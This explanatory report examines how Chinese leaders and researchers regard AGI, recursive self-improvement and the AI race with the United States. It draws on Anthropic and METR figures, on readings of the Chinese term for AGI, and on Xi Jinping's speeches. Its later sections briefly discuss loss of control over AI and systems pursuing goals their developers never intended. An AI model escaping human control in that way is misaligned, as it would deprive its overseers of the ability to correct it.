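# How Chinese officials and researchers see AGI, self-improving AI and the race with the United States

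## The speakers, the terms and the argument that an AI lead compounds

Most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are American or Chinese, and people in both countries often describe the two as being in a race. Some lab executives, researchers and policymakers in the United States expect AI to take over AI research, and they think whoever gets there first will keep pulling further ahead. Analysts outside China disagree about whether Beijing believes this. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart argued in *China's AI Strategy* (2025) that Chinese policymakers care far more about putting AI to use soon than about reaching human-level machines. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), Qian, writing from the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that view increasingly hard to sustain, though she still calls Beijing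 "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though definitions vary. Some speakers require machines to outperform people at most tasks. According to Qian, many Chinese scientists also expect a machine with general intelligence to perceive and act in the physical world. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also be read as "general-purpose AI", so official texts that use it are not necessarily referring to AGI. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

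Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving AI, with each improved system better at making the next one. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the San Francisco lab behind the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Other writers use it more loosely, for any loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, even if people still choose the problems and judge the results. A lead could grow by itself under the looser version, possibly well before anyone achieves the strict one, and Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading into the looser version now. An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that such an explosion may be hard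 to detect or rule out in advance.

Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use across firms, public services and households. A country can do well at diffusion without the best models. China's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is a diffusion policy. Compute is the computing power that labs need to train, test and run their models.

### The argument in four premises

Qian describes recursive self-improvement as the dominant theory among American frontier labs of how AGI will come about, and she traces much of the talk of racing China to it. If automating AI research is the decisive step, then whoever takes it first wins, and whatever China does with robots, open models or factory deployment hardly matters. The argument needs four premises:

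1. AI can do AI research.
2. Better AI does that research faster, so each model shortens the wait for the next.
3. Bottlenecks such as compute do not eat up the gain.
4. Rivals cannot copy the gain in time.

The evidence that AI can do a large part of the research is good, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer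 cleanly to production-scale models.

People are still better at choosing what to work on. To test this, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone on a detour and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude acted as judge and could see how the session ended. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

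Anthropic regularly tests the claim that better models work faster. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code reach the same result in less time. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions against treating these figures as real-world gains, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. The improvement from one model to the next is real, but the test covers only one narrow, well-specified piece of research.

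Speeding up one part of a process does not speed up the whole in proportion. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If AI does 80% of a lab's work ten times faster, the lab as a whole moves about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the lab could not move more than five times faster. Anthropic has already run into a version of this, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. For China, the bottleneck to watch is compute. Anthropic expects that the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods would set the pace under full recursive self-improvement. A country short of chips could then have the same software loop and get less out of it.

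The premise about copying connects the argument to a race, but a lead that compounds in ability does not necessarily grow in time. If a Chinese lab runs the same loop as an American one, six months behind, the gap in ability widens as both accelerate, yet the Chinese lab still reaches every level six months after the American one. The delay grows only if the follower's loop runs more slowly or never starts, for example because it lacks chips or because the leader keeps its methods secret.

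Anthropic at least behaves as though rivals could copy what speeds up its research. When the nonprofit evaluator METR examined that research in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Leads in released models also seem to be short, though leads in what labs keep in-house may not be. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back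 from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### Why the question is live

In 2026 American labs began to publish figures on AI's role in its own development. On September 17 Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. Anthropic placed none of its work at AL5. The company's August risk report had put the acceleration in its progress at less than twofold. Its safety policy sets a formal threshold at twofold, defined as two years of ordinary progress in one. On November 5 METR reported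 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Five days later Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended share prospectus, where the company based it on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

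It is harder to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, and its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Rodriguez also gives METR's wider range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because of the redactions. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far labs have automated their research.

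The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. Only the unreleased models contradict that argument. Anyone in Beijing or Washington who judged by public releases therefore had less reason than Anthropic's staff to believe in a compounding lead. If a lab always moves twice as fast as its rival, its lead grows by the same amount each year, and the lead compounds only if the multiple keeps rising. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Amodei's position on November 30 was that AI cannot yet build its successor but may be able to "in the near future".

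### Who speaks for China

No single text gives the Chinese view of these subjects, and a minister's speech carries different weight from a start-up founder's interview. Xi Jinping, as general secretary of the Communist Party, has the most authority, and officials at every level repeat his formulations and build policy on them. The collective decisions of the Party's top bodies rank just below his statements, above all those of the Politburo, its leadership group of about two dozen people.

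Rinehart describes the Politburo's study sessions as half-day meetings, held nearly every month, on a topic that Xi picks. An expert lectures and then Xi speaks. Afterwards state media publish a readout, an official summary of the closed meeting, that reports Xi's remarks at length and barely mentions the lecture. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the April 2025 session on AI. The readout is good evidence of what Xi wanted to say in public, but outsiders have only Zheng's statements elsewhere as a guide to his lecture.

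The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the Party's line into plans that ministries and local governments have to carry out. It issued both the 2017 AI development plan, which aims for global leadership by 2030, and AI Plus. Influence over AI policy has shifted among the ministries below it. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, show the science ministry leading from 2017, the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) dominant from 2020, and the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) gaining influence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. A ministry's text therefore reflects its own responsibilities and how strong Beijing felt at the time, as well as the leadership's view.

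The authority of a text in *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, depends on who wrote it. A speech by Xi has his authority, though the journal often publishes it months after he gave it. An essay by an official or a scholar shows that the editors found the argument acceptable, which does not make it policy. Authority varies in a similar way across state media. The Xinhua news agency's readouts and the main editorials of the *People's Daily* are close to official statements, while a signed opinion column may be one person's view within the permitted range.

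State think tanks and university scholars advise the government and influence its policy, but they cannot commit it. When the Cyberspace Administration drafted very strict rules for generative AI in April 2023, scholars published proposed changes and companies lobbied quietly. According to Singer and Sheehan, the final version that July included many of the experts' suggestions. Researchers also present their own aims in official language. Qian reports that state-backed labs have interpreted AI Plus creatively to justify research directed at AGI.

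Company founders speak for their firms and often to investors. The chief executive of the AI lab Z.ai described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company's stock market listing. Qian concedes that a sceptic could dismiss his words as salesmanship, but she takes them more seriously because scientists who had no company to list were describing a similar design.

### The chip controls and the main labs

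Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that labs use to train large models, and has revised the rules several times. Singer and Sheehan judge that the first controls had only a modest effect, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But in late 2022 the controls seemed to threaten the existence of Chinese AI.

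Seven Chinese companies come up repeatedly. Several of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify.

- **DeepSeek**, which Liang Wenfeng founded out of a hedge fund, startled the industry in early 2025 with its R1 model, and Western observers often treat it as China's one true AGI lab.
- **Zhipu**, now Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University, and puts coding agents at the centre of its work.
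- **Moonshot** is the start-up behind the Kimi models and is also investing heavily in coding agents.
- **Alibaba**, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models and has begun to make AI for robots.
- **Tencent**, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has put more of its effort into world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action.
- **ByteDance**, the company that created TikTok, regards world models as one path to AGI.
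- **MiniMax** has long concentrated on models that handle images, sound and video as well as text, and many of its Chinese peers see it as a purely commercial firm.

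## What the Chinese term for AGI means in official documents

通用人工智能 can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI" because *tongyong* describes things that serve many purposes. Today's chatbots already count as general-purpose AI, since they handle many kinds of task where older systems handled one. The choice of reading therefore matters for judging whether Beijing is backing a product that firms already sell or research whose outcome nobody knows.

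### A name for AGI that came to cover chatbots

The term 通用人工智能 began as a name for AGI, according to William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science and technology at CSET. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised "AGI" in English in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order, "general artificial intelligence", but kept "AGI" because he feared that people would misunderstand "GAI". Hannas and Chang say their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They conclude that China and the United States have the same goal in mind.

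Twenty years after the term originated, the Chinese AI industry uses it loosely. In June 2024 the trade paper China Electronics News (2024) reported that AI had already entered the stage of 通用人工智能, with large models as its main example. If the term meant AGI there, the paper was claiming that human-level machines had arrived. CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a report on the 通用人工智能 "industry" whose market figures are for large language models. The term cannot mean AGI in that report, because machines that do not exist yet have no sales or growth rate. Readers therefore have to work out the term's meaning separately in each official text, paying attention to what the drafters put next to it.

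### From the 2017 plan to the local plans

The State Council used the term in its New Generation AI Development Plan, dated July 20, 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). In his newsletter essay *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan finds it there only once, in a passing call for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of 通用人工智能.

Qian thinks readers could safely take this to mean general-purpose AI. The wording fits her view, since it describes a topic for basic research and sets no human standard for machines to meet. But it does not rule out AGI. On either reading, the drafters were describing something that did not exist in 2017.

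*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest claim for continuity. It treats the 2017 phrase as proof that the Party's idea of the AI frontier has always included AGI. But it also says that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, which its own evidence contradicts. It finds AGI ambitions in Xi's 2018 remarks to the Politburo while conceding that he did not use the term. By that standard, almost any call for frontier research would count as a call for AGI.

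The term reached the top leadership in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The readout of a Politburo meeting that month (some accounts call it a study session) included the phrase 重视通用人工智能发展, roughly "take the development of 通用人工智能 seriously". The *People's Daily* then used the same phrase as the headline of an explanatory article. Chan relies on the article for his view that the Politburo meant general AI as opposed to specialised AI, which follows fixed algorithms to do fixed tasks. The article does draw that contrast, and its example of general AI, a system that takes in text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, is also close to the models of the time.

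But Chan's evidence is more mixed than he suggests. The *People's Daily* also gave "strong AI" (强人工智能) as another name for general AI, and said it could generalise in a human-like way. "Strong AI" usually refers to machines with something like human intelligence. The newspaper seems to have merged the two meanings, perhaps because its writers saw ChatGPT as an early form of strong AI. That was a common view in early 2023, and it would explain why the readout can support both translations.

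Local governments took up the term quickly. In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. Chan thinks the city's officials use the term almost interchangeably with "AI", since they offer the usual support for computing, data, foundation models and applications. Most of the measures support this reading, including pooled computing power, open datasets for training, money for research on large-model algorithms, and applications in medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

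One item in the same measures fits his reading badly. Beijing's officials wanted to "explore new paths" to 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Large models were already the established path to general-purpose AI, and the city was funding them under other headings. The call for new paths makes more sense if the term meant something that large models might not achieve.

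The city of Beijing and the science and education ministries have backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) since 2020. According to Jamestown, its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, is a computer-vision researcher who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards 通用人工智能"), a 2026 BIGAI brochure, describes how the term has spread into official institutions. Peking and Tsinghua universities opened experimental classes in 通用人工智能 in 2021, and in 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a national key laboratory with the term in its title. In 2024 Beijing's government work report mentioned Tong Tong, a virtual little girl whom BIGAI presents as the world's first "general intelligent person". At BIGAI the term plainly means AGI, and state bodies support the work under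 that name.

Other provinces used the same term for much more ordinary things. Inner Mongolia held a 通用人工智能 application contest in December 2023 that drew over 120 companies, and opened a centre for bringing the technology into industry. Anhui wrote a three-year action plan and co-hosted a contest. Shanghai's notice of April 2025 is more ambitious and lists embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of the field. By then officials could use the term for either a robotics laboratory's thirty-year ambition or a factory chatbot, with the context making the meaning clear.

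### The sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets national priorities up to 2030. It encourages work on multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and then calls for China to 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Qian quotes the translation "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", while a more literal one would be "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The next sentence calls for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models to advance in parallel, with valuable applications driving their improvement.

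Qian's case for the AGI reading rests on these two sentences being adjacent. If 通用人工智能 meant the general-purpose AI that firms already sell, the drafters would be asking the country to explore paths towards something that they tell it to develop and deploy in the next sentence. The choice of verbs also supports her reading, because officials use "explore" for uncertain goals and "promote" for things that already exist. The list of technologies before the phrase is further evidence, since she traces much of it to scientists who were already using such terms for routes to AGI, including Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Ya-qin Zhang of Tsinghua University.

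The drafters may not have intended the contrast between the two sentences. They assemble Chinese plans from phrases that ministries and cities have already approved, and these phrases were not new in 2026. According to Jamestown Foundation, the industry ministry used nearly the same pairing of general-purpose and industry-specific models at a meeting in June 2025, and "explore paths" closely follows Beijing's measures of 2023. Also, *tongyong* clearly means "general-purpose" in the second sentence, since its opposite there is "industry-specific". A sceptic could read it the same way in the first sentence and take the goal to be a more versatile successor to today's models. Qian's argument shows that the drafters had something beyond current large models in mind, but not that they meant AI with human-level ability.

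Specialists translated the phrase differently in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short comments on the Plan from a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society rendered it as AGI, while Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, chose "general-purpose AI". Costigan argued that the Chinese adjective describes what people can use the tool for, whereas American definitions of AGI are based on human-like intelligence. But she still read the sentence as a modest nod to AGI by a government that did not want to rule it out. The choice of translation made little difference to what either of them expected Beijing to do.

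How the 2017 phrase is translated affects whether the sentence on AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan counts as a first. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the research firm Trivium China, calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the specialist newsletter AI Safety in China, calls it the first in a major national document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023. Anyone who translates the 2017 phrase as AGI would dispute Trivium's claim, but not the newsletter's.

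The Plan mentions AGI only once. The newsletter counts 30 mentions of AI in the Plan, while Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, counts 52, up from six in the previous plan. The two presumably counted differently. Qian notes that AGI is missing from the executive summary. Premier Li Qiang also left it out of his annual work report that month, though he called for faster adoption of AI agents.

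### What would prove each reading wrong

Hannas and Chang make the boldest claim, that the Chinese and English terms are interchangeable. An authoritative Chinese text that used 通用人工智能 for something already on the market would refute it. China Electronics News and CCID come close, but neither speaks for the leadership. If the planning agency equated the term with large models, that would refute the claim for the Five-Year Plan. Without such a text, Hannas and Chang's evidence from thousands of documents is a good reason to translate the term as "AGI" by default, especially in research papers, but it is a poor guide to local policy. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* has a section on the city's "AGI initiatives", which describes how exposing AI to real-world problems supports China's progress towards general AI. A translator who always writes "AGI" will mislabel some ordinary deployment as AGI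 programmes.

Qian's position depends on the term's meaning having changed between 2017 and 2026. It would be undermined if the drafters of the 2017 plan had explained at the time that they meant machines with human-level ability, or if the drafters of the 2026 Plan explained that they meant versatile commercial models. AGI would have been in national policy from the start in the first case, and would not have arrived yet in the second. Her dating also needs adjusting, because Beijing's officials wrote about new paths to 通用人工智能 three years before the national planners did, and the city was supporting an institute devoted to AGI three years before that. In 2026 the national government began using the phrase in a sense that the city already used. With that amendment, hers is the most convincing of the three accounts.

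Chan makes two separate claims: official texts that use the term mostly mean general AI, and the central government is not racing to build AGI. He published on February 15, 2026, a few weeks before the Plan, and the Plan weakened the first claim. One sentence does little damage to the second. Chan lists three things that would change his mind:

- Beijing rushes to import as many of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips as possible. At the time, officials were allowing some imports while protecting Chinese chipmakers.
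- The state centralises computing power, for example by taking over data centres from Alibaba and Tencent.
- Policy turns against open-weight models in order to keep China's best work secret.

The Plan includes some steps on computing power. Triolo points to national computing hubs and a proposal to explore "ultra-large" clusters, which labs could use to train frontier models. But Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, explains the national computing network as a way to reduce waste by sending work to underused data centres, after local governments built too many in the wrong places. Li Qiang promised support for open-source communities, though Chorzempa notes that the Plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to close their models. Chan's third test could therefore be misleading, because a lab might stop publishing its models to protect its profits, without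 any order from Beijing.

His tests would detect a state-run crash programme like the Manhattan Project, but they would probably miss a slower effort in which ministries and cities fund several laboratories at once and wait to see which approach works. The phrase "exploring paths" describes that slower effort fairly well.

### A goal without a date or a budget

The AGI sentence shows that planners accept AGI as a legitimate subject for state-supported research, and it gives scientists wording to cite in grant applications. It sets no deadline. According to AI Safety in China, "exploring pathways" implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in one route. Trivium China suggests that Beijing either is not yet convinced that making today's models bigger is the only way to more general AI or did not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

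The Plan's sentence on AGI has no figure, responsible ministry or year, although the Plan sets numerical targets for other goals. It aims to raise the mechanisation of ploughing, planting and harvesting above 80% and to achieve good water quality in about 86% of coastal waters. At a press conference that month, Zheng Shanjie, the head of the planning agency, cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Costigan observes that AGI was important enough for the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the one-year plan.

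People without a background in Chinese planning have drawn strong conclusions from such a brief reference to AGI. A forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026) inferred from the brevity that the drafters probably did not understand what AGI would mean. The brevity is just as consistent with drafters who understood it and doubted that it was near. A commenter on the post made the stronger argument that five-year plans are often linked to the promotion criteria of provincial leaders, so the sentence would commit state resources in a way that the 2017 plan had not. But provincial leaders need results they can report, and it is hard to measure how well a province has explored paths to AGI.

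Qian warns against treating the appearance of AGI in a policy document or company speech as a measure of China's determination. Labs can automate their own research without using the term, and local officials can spend money on projects labelled AGI without building anything close to it. Anhui's contest, for example, was for applications. It drew more than 300 teams from across the country, and according to the Jamestown Foundation, winners who brought their projects to the province could qualify for financing and, in some cases, provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars.

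## What Xi Jinping and the Politburo have said about AI

Xi Jinping's main published remarks on AI do not include the term 通用人工智能. The Politburo used it in April 2023 and the planners put it in the Five-Year Plan, but Xi has talked about industry, self-reliance and, increasingly, risk. Until 2026 his fullest remarks on AI came from Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Three longer texts have come out since then: two speeches to officials, printed in *Qiushi*, and a public address in Shanghai.

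### October 2018: the "lead goose"

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on October 31, 2018, fifteen months after the State Council issued its AI development plan. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on that plan, gave the lecture. According to Xinhua's readout, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" (头雁) effect. He meant that progress in AI pulls other technologies and industries along, the way a lead goose guides its flock.

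Xi also said that faster progress in AI would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition", and he wanted China to have firm control of the core technologies. He called on scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier. Most of his other remarks were about uses of AI, from factories and hospitals to elder care and public security. He discussed risk in a few lines near the end, where he asked officials to study AI's legal and ethical problems and to keep the technology "secure, reliable, and controllable".

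DigiChina's editor introduced the translation by citing the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote in 2007 that study sessions also send signals to lower officials, build consensus among leaders and help their image. The 2018 readout fits that description. A provincial official could learn from it that he should promote AI in local industry, but he would learn very little about how far or how fast Xi expected the technology to advance.

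### April 2025: self-reliance, applications and "unprecedented" risks

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on April 25, 2025, after two and a half years of American chip controls and a few months after DeepSeek released R1. In 2018, Xi had spoken of core technologies only in general terms. This time, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he named "high-end microchips and foundational software", asked for an AI hardware and software system under China's own control, and told officials to "face disparities head-on".

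Xi also wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications", a phrase that Xinhua put in its headline. He thought China was well placed for this because it has abundant data, a complete range of industries and a huge market. But he said China also needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority" in AI. The Chinese phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, refers to both moving early and gaining an advantage. Cao (2025), in *Xi urges sound AI advancement*, a report for the state-run China Daily, translated it as gaining a "first-mover advantage".

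Xi's language on risk was new. He said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges", and he asked for systems to monitor it, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He did not name any specific risks. He ended by calling AI a potential "international public good" and promising to help countries of the Global South, a theme missing from the 2018 readout.

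### Zheng Nanning's lecture

Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture that afternoon, and Xinhua reported nothing about its content or the discussion that followed.

Observers have therefore looked to Zheng's career for clues. Helen Toner of CSET, in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, called him "an old-school machine learning researcher" who specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition rather than the areas that were booming. She took the choice of Zheng as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in large language models or AGI. This is weak evidence, because computer-vision researchers can be interested in AGI too. Zhu Songchun, for example, came from the same field and runs an institute devoted to building it.

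The opposite inference would be no safer. If Zheng told the leaders he believed AI would soon improve itself in a feedback loop, they heard the idea from someone they had reason to respect. That would matter, but it would not show that they accepted it. Xi spoke after the lecture and covered tax, government procurement, schools and foreign aid, so his staff had presumably drafted his remarks beforehand. Those remarks, unlike the lecture, bind ministries and provinces.

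### How specialists read the 2025 session

Contributors to DigiChina's forum read the same few paragraphs and disagreed about what sort of competition Xi had in mind. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China believes it can beat the United States through adoption, "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence". She pointed out that after ChatGPT the government had widened access to computing power and data and had not put key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies. Paul Triolo thought the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He added that Chinese leaders were increasingly concerned that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use the advantage against them.

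Loke is right about the policy, but she leaves out Xi's statement that superiority depends on breakthroughs in basic theory. Triolo better explains the urgency about chips, but his point about AGI comes from his knowledge of the wider debate, since Xi mentioned neither AGI nor the United States in the published remarks. If Triolo is right, Chinese leaders take the compounding argument seriously at least as a guide to what Americans intend, which doesn't mean they believe it.

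Toner was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The readout did not mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents, let alone AGI or superintelligence. She concluded only that the Politburo did not want to put these subjects at the centre for an outside audience, "and perhaps in their own thinking as well". Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, saw more openness to AGI. She noted that Xi wanted AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in research, a phrase AI developers also use, and judged that policymakers tacitly supported AGI so long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. But Xi applied the phrase to how scientists in every field work, so it is better evidence of his interest in AI as a tool for science than of his interest in AGI.

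The specialists also differed on how much the warning about risk would change. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new for the leadership and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document. But they doubted that the speech would speed up the work of standards bodies, which already had detailed plans. They concluded that Xi had given existing policy more weight without changing its direction.

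Xi's later speeches mostly support Wagner and Zhou. He asked for the same monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems in January 2026 and again that July, but he became more explicit about the dangers they were meant to address.

### January 2026: "epoch-making" and "out of control"

On January 20, 2026, Xi spoke to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School in Beijing. People's Daily (2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang chaired the meeting and that the rest of the Standing Committee, the Politburo's seven-member inner circle, attended. English-language media focused on the phrase "epoch-making technological transformation," which Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) says Xi used to describe AI. That article credits the South China Morning Post, and TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making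 technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026) credits Tom's Hardware, so both rely on the South China Morning Post's report.

The phrase is not in the text of the speech that *Qiushi* published at the end of April. The editors may have cut or reworded it, or reporters may have taken it from another account of the session. In the published version, Xi says that a new technological revolution, with AI as its leading example, is making "accelerating breakthroughs" (加速突破) and changing how people produce, live, learn and work. He says it has also brought "latent dangers" (潜在隐患). His two examples of changes that officials had to watch closely were AI and China's ageing and shrinking population.

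Xi then warned officials against rushing into new industries just because everyone else was, throwing away the strengths of traditional ones, and building new infrastructure so far ahead of demand that it goes to waste. This may suggest that he did not expect one breakthrough to settle the competition within a few years, since a leader who did would probably worry less about building too much. But Xi was talking to the people responsible for wasteful local projects, and he would have had reason to restrain them whatever he expected from AI.

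Ten days later the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", a category that includes quantum technology, fusion energy and embodied AI. In remarks that *Qiushi* also published in full, Xi said China was in the world's first tier and was keeping pace or even leading in more and more fields, though it still had many weaknesses. He wanted researchers to explore several technical routes and adjust as results came in. He also warned local governments against "burning money" (烧钱) on fashionable projects.

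In the same speech, Xi listed "technology out of control" (技术失控) among the new risks that monitoring and emergency systems should address, along with ethical failures and the abuse of data. The warning covered all future industries, so he could have had gene editing or brain implants in mind as easily as AI.

### July 2026: human control and national security

On July 17, 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time he had attended it in person. The audience included the UN Secretary-General and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, the Associated Press reported (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). The government released his keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), in Chinese and English, which makes it the best source for what he wanted foreigners to hear.

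Xi made four recommendations, on open innovation, security, cultural diversity and global governance. Under security, he asked countries to ensure "that AI is always under human control" and to take both "inherent and secondary" risks seriously. He then urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan describe this as a longstanding Chinese complaint. Its background is American-led technology restrictions, so the passage on safety is also a protest against export controls. Xi did not address the argument some Americans make for those controls, that a lead in AI could grow by itself.

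He returned to the subject of control at the end. In the official English version, he said AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese version links the two more closely: the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control (防范失控).

Arcesati believes this is the first time Xi is known to have spoken of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. She notes that the older official word, "controllable" (可控), can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi used it in two of these senses in April 2025, once for chips and software free of foreign dependence and once for AI that is safe and reliable. "Human control" is less ambiguous, but she is not convinced that Chinese leaders share the worry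 of many Western safety researchers that an AI system may come to pursue goals its developers never intended. An essay in *Qiushi* the day before the speech put more emphasis on the broader concern of preserving human judgement and power.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the forum, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it only in passing, and now Xi had given it a prominent place. She links the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem. As the models neared the frontier, Beijing, if it wanted to lead, needed to show that it shared other countries' concerns. The Shanghai audience could explain some of Xi's emphasis, because a speaker at a conference on global governance would be expected to discuss safety.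 But Lu notes that Xi had also given AI safety more substantive attention a few days earlier, before a domestic audience at a national science and technology conference.

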